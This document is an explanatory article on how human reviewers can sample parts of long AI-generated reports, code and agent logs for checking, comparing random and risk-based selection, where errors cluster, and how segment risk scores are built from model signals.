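# Choosing which parts of a long AI output people should check: stratified, importance-weighted and risk-based selection

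## Why only part of a long AI output is checked

People increasingly depend on AI output that is too long to check in full, such as research reports, mathematical proofs, software, and the logs that AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) keep of their actions. Whoever has to vouch for such an output checks part of it and infers the quality of the rest, as an auditor does with a company's invoices. Suppose an AI system has written a report on hospital infections that makes 1,000 factual claims. A reviewer who has time to check only 100 of them must decide which ones to check.

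Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from survey statistics. A *segment* is the unit that a person checks. Here it is one claim, but in other outputs it might be a sentence, a step in a proof or a single action by an agent. The *frame* is the full list of segments that the reviewer selects from, here all 1,000 claims. The *checking budget* is the number of segments the reviewer can check, or the time available for checking them. A *human verdict* is the reviewer's decision that a segment is right or wrong. A *risk score* is a number that predicts, before any checking, how likely a segment is to be wrong.

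### Reviewing time is the scarce input

Checking every claim in a long AI output takes too much expert time. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a test collection from "deep research reports", the long literature syntheses that AI agents write after searching the web. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a specialist can need hours to verify one. The team therefore asked PhD-level experts to check 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important and looked risky. The finished collection has 944 claims from 20 reports and took over 400 expert-hours, or roughly 25 minutes a claim, including later rounds in which the experts reviewed disputed verdicts. At that pace, our 1,000-claim report would take about 420 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work, and the 100 checks would take about one week.

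Little of that time goes on reading. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the reader has to work out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts. The verdicts are also often wrong. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the real ones, most of them errors that the team had planted, and experts working alone judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after three rounds of weighing evidence from AI verifiers. The arithmetic below treats every human verdict as correct, so it overstates reviewers' accuracy.

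AI can produce code faster than people can review it. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude was writing more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to check those lines. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. Automated review helps, but in a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that a Claude reviewer reading every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

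Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied human review of public code in AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Where the researchers detected no AI use, the share of changes that got at least one human review held steady at about 80%. Cleaner code could explain some of the drop in comments, which the researchers call only suggestive of reduced attention.

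This is relevant to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems with a limited amount of human attention. Researchers in that field expected AI output to become too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that its volume threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats human judgement as a finite supply that does not grow when agents can produce more patches.

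### Two ways to spend 100 checks

Suppose that the risk score sorts the claims in the report on hospital infections into three groups, and that errors are more common where the score predicts them.

| Risk group | Claims | Share wrong | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Medium | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Low | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| Whole report | 1,000 | 7.2% | 72 |

The reviewer knows only the first two columns, because finding the true values in the last two would require a full check. Claims in the high-risk group are fifteen times as likely to be wrong as those in the low-risk group, but the high-risk group contains fewer than half of the errors because the other groups are much bigger.

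The simplest plan ignores the risk score. In *simple random sampling*, the reviewer picks 100 claims so that every possible set of 100 is equally likely. Each claim's *inclusion probability*, the chance of being picked, is fixed before checking. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Because these probabilities are known, the reviewer can draw conclusions about claims that nobody checked. Statistics Canada defines probability sampling as sampling in which every unit's inclusion probability is known and greater than zero.

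On average this plan finds about 7 errors. The share of errors in the sample is also an unbiased estimate of the share in the report: if the reviewer could repeat the draw many times, the estimates would average out at 7.2%. Any single draw will miss by some amount, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that miss. For a true error rate $p$ and $n$ checks it is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.072 \times 0.928}{100}} \approx 0.026,$$

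or 2.6 percentage points. The approximation is slightly pessimistic, because the reviewer has seen a tenth of the report and is uncertain only about the remainder. The finite population correction in the University of Arizona's *Simple Random Sampling and Systematic Sampling* multiplies the squared standard error by $(N-n)/N$, where $N$ is the size of the frame. Here that factor is 0.9, and the result drops to about 2.5 points.

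This is not very precise. About 19 draws in 20 will give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, or between roughly 2% and 12%. A reviewer would have to check about 400 claims to get a standard error of one percentage point.

Now suppose the reviewer instead checks the 100 claims with the highest risk scores. This plan finds 30 errors, about four times as many for the same effort, but it is a very poor way to measure the report's error rate. Using the 30% error rate among the checked claims for the whole report would overstate the true rate by a factor of about four. Dividing the 30 errors by all 1,000 claims gives 3%, which is too low because it counts every unchecked claim as correct. The 900 unchecked claims contain another 42 errors, 30 in the medium-risk group and 12 in the low-risk group.

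The reviewer cannot calculate those 42 from the 100 verdicts, because the plan gave the other 900 claims an inclusion probability of zero. The verdicts carry no information about those claims unless the reviewer trusts the risk score. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that reweighting the results can remove the bias from uneven selection, but only if every item had some chance of being selected.

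Checking more claims does not correct the raw rate either. With 400 checks on the riskiest claims, the reviewer would find 60 of the 72 errors and report a rate of 15%, still about double the true rate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same problem. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each case's true value equals its score, so the true average is 0.5. The auditor checks every case that scores above 0.5 and only a small fraction of the others. The plain average of the checked cases is therefore close to 0.75, however many cases the auditor sees.

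This error is easy to make with published figures. After the planted errors are removed, 27.0% of the claims in the test portion of the DeepFact collection lacked support. Huang and colleagues chose claims for importance and risk, which suits the collection's purpose of testing fact-checking systems on hard cases. Their 27.0% therefore corresponds to the 30% in the example above, and the rate across whole reports by deep research agents could be much lower.

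### Finding errors, measuring them and training on them

Random selection and risk-based selection are good at different jobs, and a third job pulls in yet another direction.

A reviewer who wants to find and fix errors does better to check the riskiest claims. Correcting the 30 errors found there leaves 42 in the report, whereas the random plan leaves about 65 because about 93 of its 100 checks fall on correct claims. A careful reviewer would also consider how much harm each error could do, since a wrong infection rate in the summary does more damage than a wrong publication year in a footnote.

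Someone deciding whether to publish the report, or which of two AI systems to use for the next one, needs to know the error rate. Checks that confirm a claim help estimate that rate, because they are evidence about the hundreds of similar claims that nobody checked.

Verdicts can also be used as training labels for the model that wrote the report or the one that assigns the risk scores. The useful segments to check are then the ones the model will learn most from. If 20 of the high-risk errors come from one misread spreadsheet column, a reviewer fixing the report needs to find all 20, but a model may learn to avoid the mistake from the first few, and further checks on that column would then teach it very little.

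Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Active Testing* why a rule for choosing training examples does not carry over to measurement. Selection for training usually avoids cases whose outcome is inherently noisy, because more labels will not make them predictable. Those cases still produce errors, so an estimate of the error rate has to include them. The bias from picking informative examples also only harms measurement, although Farquhar and colleagues found that it can help when training neural networks on little data. If an evaluator labels the cases a model is least certain about, the plain average will probably overestimate the model's error, and Kossen and colleagues expect the distortion to be worse for overconfident models.

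Tax authorities have faced this conflict for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate kinds of audit that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs. The first covers a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, drawn separately within groups of similar taxpayers. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide and to train a model that predicts which returns are suspicious. The second kind is meant to collect money, and it targets returns that the model rates as likely to need a large correction. The IRS does not use the results of these targeted audits to estimate unpaid tax or to train the model.

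Henderson and colleagues simulated different selection rules on the random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the outcome of every return. Each rule could pick 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Random selection recovered $12.7 million over the whole period. A greedy rule, which always took the returns with the highest predicted corrections, recovered $43.6 million. It also audited fewer honest taxpayers, since 36.5% of its audits ended with essentially no change to the return, compared with 53.1% under random selection.

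The greedy rule's estimate of the average correction, however, was off by 16.4%, compared with 1.5% for random selection. This error remained even though the estimate came from a predictive model fitted to the audit results and applied to the whole population, rather than a simple average of the audited returns. The greedy estimates varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 8.8% against 14.7% for random selection, but they tended to be wrong in the same direction.

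The precision a measurement needs depends on who will use it. Federal guidance from 2018, which Henderson and colleagues quote, asked agencies to estimate their improper payment rates to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Meeting that standard for the report on hospital infections would take about 220 random checks, more than twice as many as the budget allows.

The reviewer could follow the IRS and split the 100 checks, using 50 for the riskiest claims and 50 for claims drawn at random from the whole report. This would find about 18 errors, 12 fewer than the risk-based plan finds. The random half would still give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but its standard error, about 3.7 points, would be larger than the random plan's.

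## Where errors fall in long outputs

The risk-based plan for the report on hospital infections worked because the risk score sorted the claims into groups with very different error rates. A score can do this only if errors cluster in claims that share some feature the reviewer can see before checking. Two candidates are a claim's position in the output and its type. Both have some predictive value, but the type of claim or step predicts errors much better.

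### Position in the text

In an early study, *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues split biographies written by language models into short factual statements and checked each one. Errors were more common for people rarely mentioned in public sources and for facts that came later in the biography.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, looked for the same decline in summaries. Four fairly small models summarised Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with a target length of up to 30% of the article. The scoring was automatic. One model split each sentence into small factual statements. A second model compared each statement with the article piece by piece, scored how well each piece supported it, and kept the highest score. The researchers then cut every summary into five equal parts and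 averaged the scores in each part. For the longest articles, the averages were:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which reports the fall from 0.76 to 0.61 for GPT-4o mini. The main text reports the same fall for Llama, so one of the labels must be wrong. In both versions, the last fifth of Llama's output is its worst.

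Mistral showed no steady decline. At six of the eight article lengths, the last fifth of its long summaries scored at least as well as the average of the first four. But in its short summaries of 100 to 200 words, the last fifth scored worse at seven of the eight lengths. So the pattern can change within one model when the user asks for a longer text.

The decline is also shallow. If the error rate is proportional to the distance between the score and 1, the last fifth of a Llama summary has about 1.4 times the error rate of the rest, whichever label is right. If the 72 errors in the report on hospital infections followed this pattern, about 18 would be in the last 200 claims, compared with 14 if errors were spread evenly. A reviewer who used all 100 checks there would find about 9 errors. Random selection finds 7, and checking the riskiest claims finds 30.

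Yang and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline. The first is that summaries tend to begin with the main points, which the source supports best, and end with weaker material. If so, human-written summaries should decline too. The team scored human-written summaries of news articles in the same way, and their scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. Scores for Llama's summaries of the same kind of article fell below 0.6 in the final part. The order of material therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

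The second explanation is that, as the summary grows, the model may give more weight to its own sentences and less to the article. A language model weighs earlier text through a mechanism called attention when it produces the next word. In Llama, the average attention weights for the last sentence of a summary were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences, while in Mistral the weights were similar for all three. This fits the difference between the two models, but it is only a correlation.

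The way a system produces the text also affects where errors fall. When Llama summarised an article in chunks and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. Another technique, which adjusts the model's choice of words to resolve conflicts between the source and what the model has memorised, widened the gap to 15.8 points because it improved the first four fifths but left the last unchanged.

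Position may partly be a proxy for how much material the model has left. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested three older models that describe images on 500 photographs. Invented objects tended to appear late in the descriptions. They appeared earlier when the researchers cropped each photograph to about the central third, or gave the model two sentences of description and asked for other details. Giving it more sentences moved the invented objects earlier still. The researchers suggest that when a model runs short of things it can recognise, it adds plausible ones instead.

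If the same holds for written reports, passages with thin sources are the risky ones. In the report on hospital infections, one such passage could be an early section on a country that collects little data.

### How one error leads to others

Errors also cluster because later claims depend on earlier ones. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking every clue. One clue gave a range of years in which the losing player had turned professional, but the agent matched it to the winner, Zhao Xintong, and went on to an answer based on the wrong match. Annotators marked four of the run's eight segments as errors, and all four followed from the same hasty choice.

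Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether later errors in an answer depend on an earlier one. They put 200 obscure factual questions to three models and kept 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. They cut each answer off at the first wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue. Two annotators then judged the later claims without knowing which version they were reading. With the correction, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

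Two control conditions are evidence against the idea that the models knew the truth and had been trapped by their own first mistake. When the researchers inserted a different wrong fact, 60.8% of the continuations had no later error, compared with 54.6% when they inserted the correct fact, a difference that chance could easily produce. When they asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

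Some of the improvement may also come from how the team chose the answers. Every original answer contained further claims based on a mistake, so almost any rewrite would probably contain fewer errors. Most of the answers (72 of 111) came from one small model, ALLaM-2-7B. The experiment supports the view that a model's first claim affects what it writes next, but it does not show that correcting one fact fixes the rest of the answer.

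The dependence is easier to see in longer tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs in which agents worked in a computer terminal, fixed software or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run and agreed well on its location (kappa 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the terminal and software runs, which had a label for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs.

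A hard task can produce several wrong steps in a row even if none of them leads to the next. Rahman and colleagues therefore asked a language model to classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them were consequences. The errors that started a failure were more often in reasoning and planning. Recovery also varied by task. Software agents often recovered because feedback from their environment exposed the problem, while agents working in a terminal more often noticed a mistake but stayed stuck.

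These streaks affect how much a reviewer learns from each check. Suppose a step has a 5% chance of being wrong after a right step and a 60% chance after a wrong one. About 11% of all steps are then wrong, in streaks that last 2.5 steps on average. A reviewer learns about as much about the overall error rate from ten steps in a row as from three or four scattered ones, because neighbouring steps tend to be right or wrong together. A reviewer who only wants to find errors can take advantage of the streaks by reading the step after each wrong one.

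### Stages of an agent's work

The snooker run is one of 2,790 that Wang and colleagues collected to build TELBench, which tests whether AI systems can find errors in an agent's log. The runs cover 465 research tasks, each attempted by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). The researchers divided each log into segments that each had a single aim, such as a search or a comparison of candidates. Two language models proposed possible errors, and human experts checked them against the full log, revising labels or adding new ones.

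Retrieval, which includes searching and opening sources, was the most common stage, but only 2.9% of its segments contained an error. Errors appeared in 60.5% of decision-making segments, where the agent chooses between candidates, and 51.8% of finalization segments, where it writes the answer. Error counts alone would hide this contrast because retrieval is so common. A decision-making segment was about 21 times as likely to contain an error as a retrieval segment, compared with a factor of 1.4 for the last fifth of a summary.

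Part of this gap follows from the definition of an error. Annotators marked a segment as wrong if it introduced, relied on or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. They did not penalise failed searches or tentative guesses. Agents mostly commit to judgements when they make decisions and write up the answer, so errors under this definition will tend to appear at those stages. A bad decision also counts again if the final answer repeats it.

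Unlike errors in summaries, the first errors in failed runs clustered in the earliest and latest segments of the log. A reviewer who read only the end would miss many of the mistakes that made a run go wrong.

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound. At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs, but also in 36.9% of the successful ones. In one successful run, the agent named the right essay on the Crimean War but lacked evidence for some of its reasoning. Most segments had no errors even in failed runs, where 17.4% contained errors, compared with 6.3% in successful runs.

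Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs that contained them failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, such as skipping one of the task's requirements or fixing on one candidate too early. A reviewer who wants to prevent wrong answers might therefore prioritize some rare faults over common ones.

Errors are similarly concentrated in the logs of research agents that run their own experiments. In *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rediscover the main finding of a published machine learning paper, starting from its research question. Most failures arose when the agents planned the study or drew conclusions from it, and fewer when they wrote and ran the code. Reviewing time is probably better spent on the plan and conclusions in such logs than on the long stretch of code between them.

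### Kinds of claim in research reports

Huang and colleagues sorted the errors they had seen in research reports by the stage of work at which each arose. While collecting sources, a system may invent a reference or credit a finding to the wrong paper. While analysing the sources, it may misread the evidence, merge separate facts into one misleading claim, or reverse cause and effect. While generalising, it may drop a qualification or extend a result to cases that the evidence does not cover.

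The report on hospital infections could contain all of these errors. It might cite a real paper for an infection rate that the paper does not give. It might say that long stays cause infections when the evidence shows that infections prolong stays. It might also turn a result from intensive care units in one country into a claim about hospitals in general. A reviewer can catch the first error by opening the cited paper, but may need to know the wider literature to catch the other two.

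Some systems make each kind of error much more often than others. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared three open-source research systems on 20 questions. In each system, some agents search and summarise, others may write notes or chapters, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. GPT-5 mini judged whether the cited sources supported each sentence that needed a citation. When the sources did not support a sentence, the researchers traced the error to the agent that introduced it. They called the error a hallucination if that agent's input did not support the sentence, and a citation fault if the input did support it but the citations were missing or incomplete.

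| System | Sentences that failed the citation check | Hallucinations among traced errors | Implied share of sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 41% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 72% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 93% | 95% | 88% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, so it is only a rough guide. It shows that MS-Agent failed the citation check far more often than AI-Q but probably invented less. MS-Agent's failed citations were usually record-keeping errors. TrajectoryKit ran on a smaller model, and its failed citations nearly always involved invention, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. Someone who had learned from MS-Agent's reports to treat bad citations as a minor fault would seriously underestimate how much TrajectoryKit invented.

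The same study suggests that claims combining several sources are more likely to contain mistakes than claims drawn from one. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's search agent summarised all the results of a query together and made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. The automatic judge's label also matched the human one on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

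Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, found an equally sharp contrast between two other systems. GPT-5 judged each system's output on 100 research tasks. Open Deep Research drifted from the user's request in 51 tasks and made claims that went beyond its sources in 25. Step Deep Research drifted in 7 and went beyond its sources in 80. The two systems also ran on different models, so the study cannot separate the effects of system design and model.

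### Whether the patterns carry over to other systems

A reviewer who wants to use these patterns has to estimate them again for the model and task at hand. The studies of position used models that were small or already old at publication, and even the newer models in TELBench date from 2025. Two models of similar size and training can also handle the same bad input differently. Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement in a text and asked models to answer from that text. At 2.8 billion parameters, an attention-based model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, while a model with a different architecture but the same training data repeated it in 566.

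The same model can make different errors on different tasks. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on several sets of search problems. On one set, its most common fault was writing poor search queries, which it did in 41 of 100 tasks, and it stopped searching too early in 20. On another, it stopped too early in 75 and wrote poor queries in 3. Small changes to a system can also shift the pattern of errors. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information, the orchestrator's share of the errors in the final report fell from 84.7% to 77.0%.

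Automatic scores add another source of doubt. The method Yang and colleagues used compares each statement with one piece of the source at a time, so it may give a low score to a true statement that combines two distant passages. If the end of a summary contains more such statements, part of the apparent decline comes from the scoring. The recovery in the human-written summaries suggests that scoring doesn't explain the whole decline. The scores are even less reliable as measures of the error rate. For the longest articles, Llama's summaries scored about 0.74 on average, but a second automatic method, based on GPT-4, rated them 86.8% faithful.

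Labels first suggested by a language model can also skew counts of where errors fall. When Wang and colleagues asked AI systems to find the errors in the snooker run from TELBench, most of the simpler set-ups flagged only the visible contradiction about Zhao and missed the hasty choice that had caused it. If the models that proposed the original labels had the same weakness, early errors would be undercounted wherever the experts did not add them.

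Stronger error patterns take fewer checks to confirm in a new model. If the TELBench rates held, fifty checks on retrieval segments would be expected to find one or two errors and fifty on decision segments about 30, which is enough to confirm a large difference. The position effect is much harder to confirm. In the report on hospital infections, it would mean an error rate of about 9.2% in the last fifth and 6.7% elsewhere. With 100 random checks, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the difference. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 3,000 random checks, or 100 checks on each of 30 similar reports.

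## How a segment gets its risk score

The three risk groups in the report on hospital infections came from a risk score. To produce one, software splits the report into segments, computes one or more signals for each, and combines the signals into a predicted probability of error. If some errors matter more than others, it multiplies that probability by the harm the error would do.

### Splitting the text

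*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a biography of Madonna written by a language model. One sentence credits her with 20 Grammy Awards, a Golden Globe Award and an Emmy Award, and the number of awards is wrong. If the whole sentence is one segment, the software can only flag all of it, and the reviewer has to look up every award to find the error. The Grammy count can get its own high score if a language model first splits the sentence into one claim per award.

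Splitting also changes the error rate, because one wrong claim makes a whole sentence wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of five models tested in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026). In the biographies it wrote, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences, which contained about five claims each on average. At that ratio, the report on hospital infections would have 200 sentences. If its 72 errors fell at random, the error rate would be 7.2% per claim, but about 31% of sentences would contain at least one error.

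Very small claims can get misleading scores. One scoring method turns each claim into a question and tests whether the model answers it consistently. Bouchard and colleagues show how this fails for "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give several different correct answers to a question about her profession. The full sentence lists all five professions, so the question it produces has only one complete answer.

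### Signals from the model that wrote the text

Researchers usually judge a signal by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong segment gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three risk groups in the report on hospital infections have an AUROC of 0.78.

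The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to each word as it generated the text. The product of these probabilities is a score for the whole claim, and a low score suggests uncertainty. But Fadeeva and colleagues point out that the uncertainty can be about which claim to make next, how to word it, or what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact has much to do with accuracy.

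Their method, *claim-conditioned probability*, tries to remove the first two. For each word, the software takes the model's ten likeliest alternatives and puts each into the claim in turn. A small language model then judges whether the new version means the same as the original, contradicts it, or does neither. The software ignores the "neither" group, which would have started a different kind of claim, and calculates

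$$\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}.$$

Suppose a model has written "The study covered" and gives "40" a probability of 0.3, "forty" 0.1, "50" 0.1 and "intensive" 0.5. "Intensive" would begin a different claim, about wards. The model writes "40". Its raw probability is low, but its claim-conditioned probability is 0.8, which is the total for "40" and "forty" (0.4) divided by the total for all three numbers (0.5). Most of the uncertainty was about what to mention, and some was about spelling. The software multiplies the claim-conditioned probabilities of all the words in the claim, counting words such as "the" as 1, and subtracts the product from 1 to get the risk score.

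On English biographies by four models, this method had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product of probabilities. It added at most 8% to the running time. Every method the team tested did worse as they included later sentences, which is discouraging for long reports. This method also needs the model's word probabilities, which companies often restrict.

A second family of signals needs only text. The software gives the model the same prompt several times and tests whether the new answers support each claim in the original. With $m$ new answers, the agreement score for a claim $s$ is

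$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{answer } j \text{ supports } s).$$

Graph-based scores extend this idea. The software also splits the new answers into claims, merges duplicates, and links each claim to every answer that supports it. One version, closeness centrality, gives higher scores to claims that are only a few links away from the other claims and answers, so support from an answer that contains many of the claims counts for more.

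Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on ten combinations of model and dataset, with ten new answers per prompt. The best simple agreement score had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.79, and the best graph-based score between 0.66 and 0.80. In all ten combinations, simple agreement had the highest AUROC or came within 0.01 of it. It needed about 11 extra model calls per prompt, compared with about 31 for the graph-based scores, and five new answers worked almost as well as ten. Turning claims into questions did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65. When the team scored sentences instead of claims, no method exceeded 0.72.

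An AUROC of 0.8 is useful but far from decisive. When the team discarded the less certain half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. This means about 46% of the discarded claims were wrong, so a reviewer checking that half would find errors about 1.6 times as often as one checking claims at random.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) identifies a weakness in resampling. A model writing a biography may get the person's profession wrong and then invent a life to match. Its other attempts can contain the same invention and so agree with one another, even though the model gives inconsistent answers when asked about the profession alone. *IUQ* therefore combines the agreement score with separate questions about each claim. It lowers the score of a claim that conflicts with the answers, and the scores of the claims that follow it.

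They tested several signals on the same claims. The table shows the average AUROC for the five models whose word probabilities they could read.

| Signal | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (average word probability) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Highest uncertainty at any word | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Agreement across new answers | 0.85 | 0.73 |
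| Closeness centrality | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Agreement plus separate questions | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The gap between the first three rows and the last three is much larger than any difference within either group. Carrying doubt forward to later claims helped very little, raising the AUROC for biographies from 0.849 to 0.856 in a comparison on four models.

All these figures depend on automatic grading against Wikipedia. Fadeeva and colleagues tested a grader of this kind on 100 claims they had labelled by hand, and it was right 77% of the time. The models were also writing from memory, whereas an agent that reads sources would have to repeat its research for each new version of the report on hospital infections. That could cost a lot, and a new version might leave out a true claim because it covered other material.

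Asking a model how confident it is takes less computation. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence ranked claims less well than agreement or graph-based scores but better than methods that turn claims into questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) tested whether stated confidence can be used to select items for human review. Four models sorted tweets about 16 disasters into categories, then estimated the probability that each label was right. A disaster manager would review the 20% of labels with the lowest estimates.

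Reviewing the selected tweets beat reviewing a random 20% in 63 of 64 comparisons. With GPT-4o mini on tweets about an earthquake in Chile, the review would raise accuracy from 82% to 92%, compared with about 86% for a random selection. On tweets about an earthquake in California, it would raise accuracy from 74% to 80%, only about one point better than random. Both results depend on the manager correcting every mistake in the selected tweets.

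The researchers also gave the models a list of up to 100 labelled tweets and asked them to pick out the doubtful ones. This was faster, but shuffling the list changed which tweets the models picked. The models returned too many tweets or too few, and sometimes altered the identifiers. Someone with 1,000 claims to review should therefore ask for a separate estimate for each claim, rather than ask a model to pick the worst 100 from the whole list.

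A *probe* instead uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a claim. Researchers record these for claims that people have already labelled right or wrong, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier can then score new claims with very little computation. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), probes are effective but need expensive human labels and often fail when the subject changes. They also require access to the model's internals.

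### Checks against a source

An *autorater*, a model that gives a verdict on every segment, can compare a claim with the document it describes. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for peer reviews, which sometimes misstate what a paper contains. The paper tests it on comments labelled by experts. Of 6,466 comments on natural language processing papers, 308 (4.8%) contained a factual error.

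The obvious method is to give a strong model, GPT-5.5, the whole paper and one comment at a time. This method had an AUROC of 0.632 and cost about 2.2 cents per comment. Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only the probability that a statement is true of a document, did no better than guessing on whole comments. PremiseCheck uses both models. GPT-5.5 rewrites the comment as a few explicit statements without seeing the paper, Jev checks each statement against the paper, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score. The cheapest version of PremiseCheck had an AUROC of 0.631 and cost about half a cent per comment.

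Splitting improved Jev but also caused mistakes. Song and colleagues examined 50 correct comments that PremiseCheck had rated as suspicious, and traced 29 of these wrong ratings to the rewriting step. In one example, a reviewer had written "paper", probably meaning a different paper. GPT-5.5 changed it to "the paper", which made a correct comment false.

The wording of the question to Jev also mattered. Asking in several ways whether the paper contradicted a statement gave an AUROC of 0.676. This worked better than asking whether the paper supported the statement, because statements that the paper never mentions also score badly on a question about support. In the report on hospital infections, however, a claim that its cited source never mentions is itself a fault, so asking about support may work better there.

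### Length and other plain features

Some useful signals, such as position, claim type and length, need no model. *The Illusion of Progress* tested detectors on short answers to three sets of factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One simple baseline was the average length of ten answers to the same question, with longer answers counted as riskier. For Mistral, average length had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore, which analyses the model's activations, and 0.732 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between answers. For Llama, average length scored slightly below both. Eigenscore's correlation with length was above 0.8 for both models, so it may largely have been measuring length.

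These were whole answers from small models, but length also did well in Song and colleagues' data. Adding PremiseCheck's score to the length of the comment raised the AUROC by 3.3 points, to 0.702, so length alone must have scored about 0.669. That is higher than GPT-5.5 (0.632) or the cheapest version of PremiseCheck (0.631) when they judged comments one at a time, and slightly lower than the version that checked for contradictions (0.676). A long comment has more room for errors, so length may help less once software has split the text into single claims. Length is still worth testing before paying for a more elaborate method.

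### From signals to a probability

Combining signals helps when they make different mistakes. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and PremiseCheck each judge all the comments in a review together, which improved their AUROCs to 0.678 and 0.690. They then ranked the comments by each score and averaged the ranks. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.56, and their average reached an AUROC of 0.715.

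An average rank gives an order but not a probability. To get a probability, a reviewer needs some segments that people have already judged, perhaps from earlier reports by the same system. A common tool is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each signal and converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.

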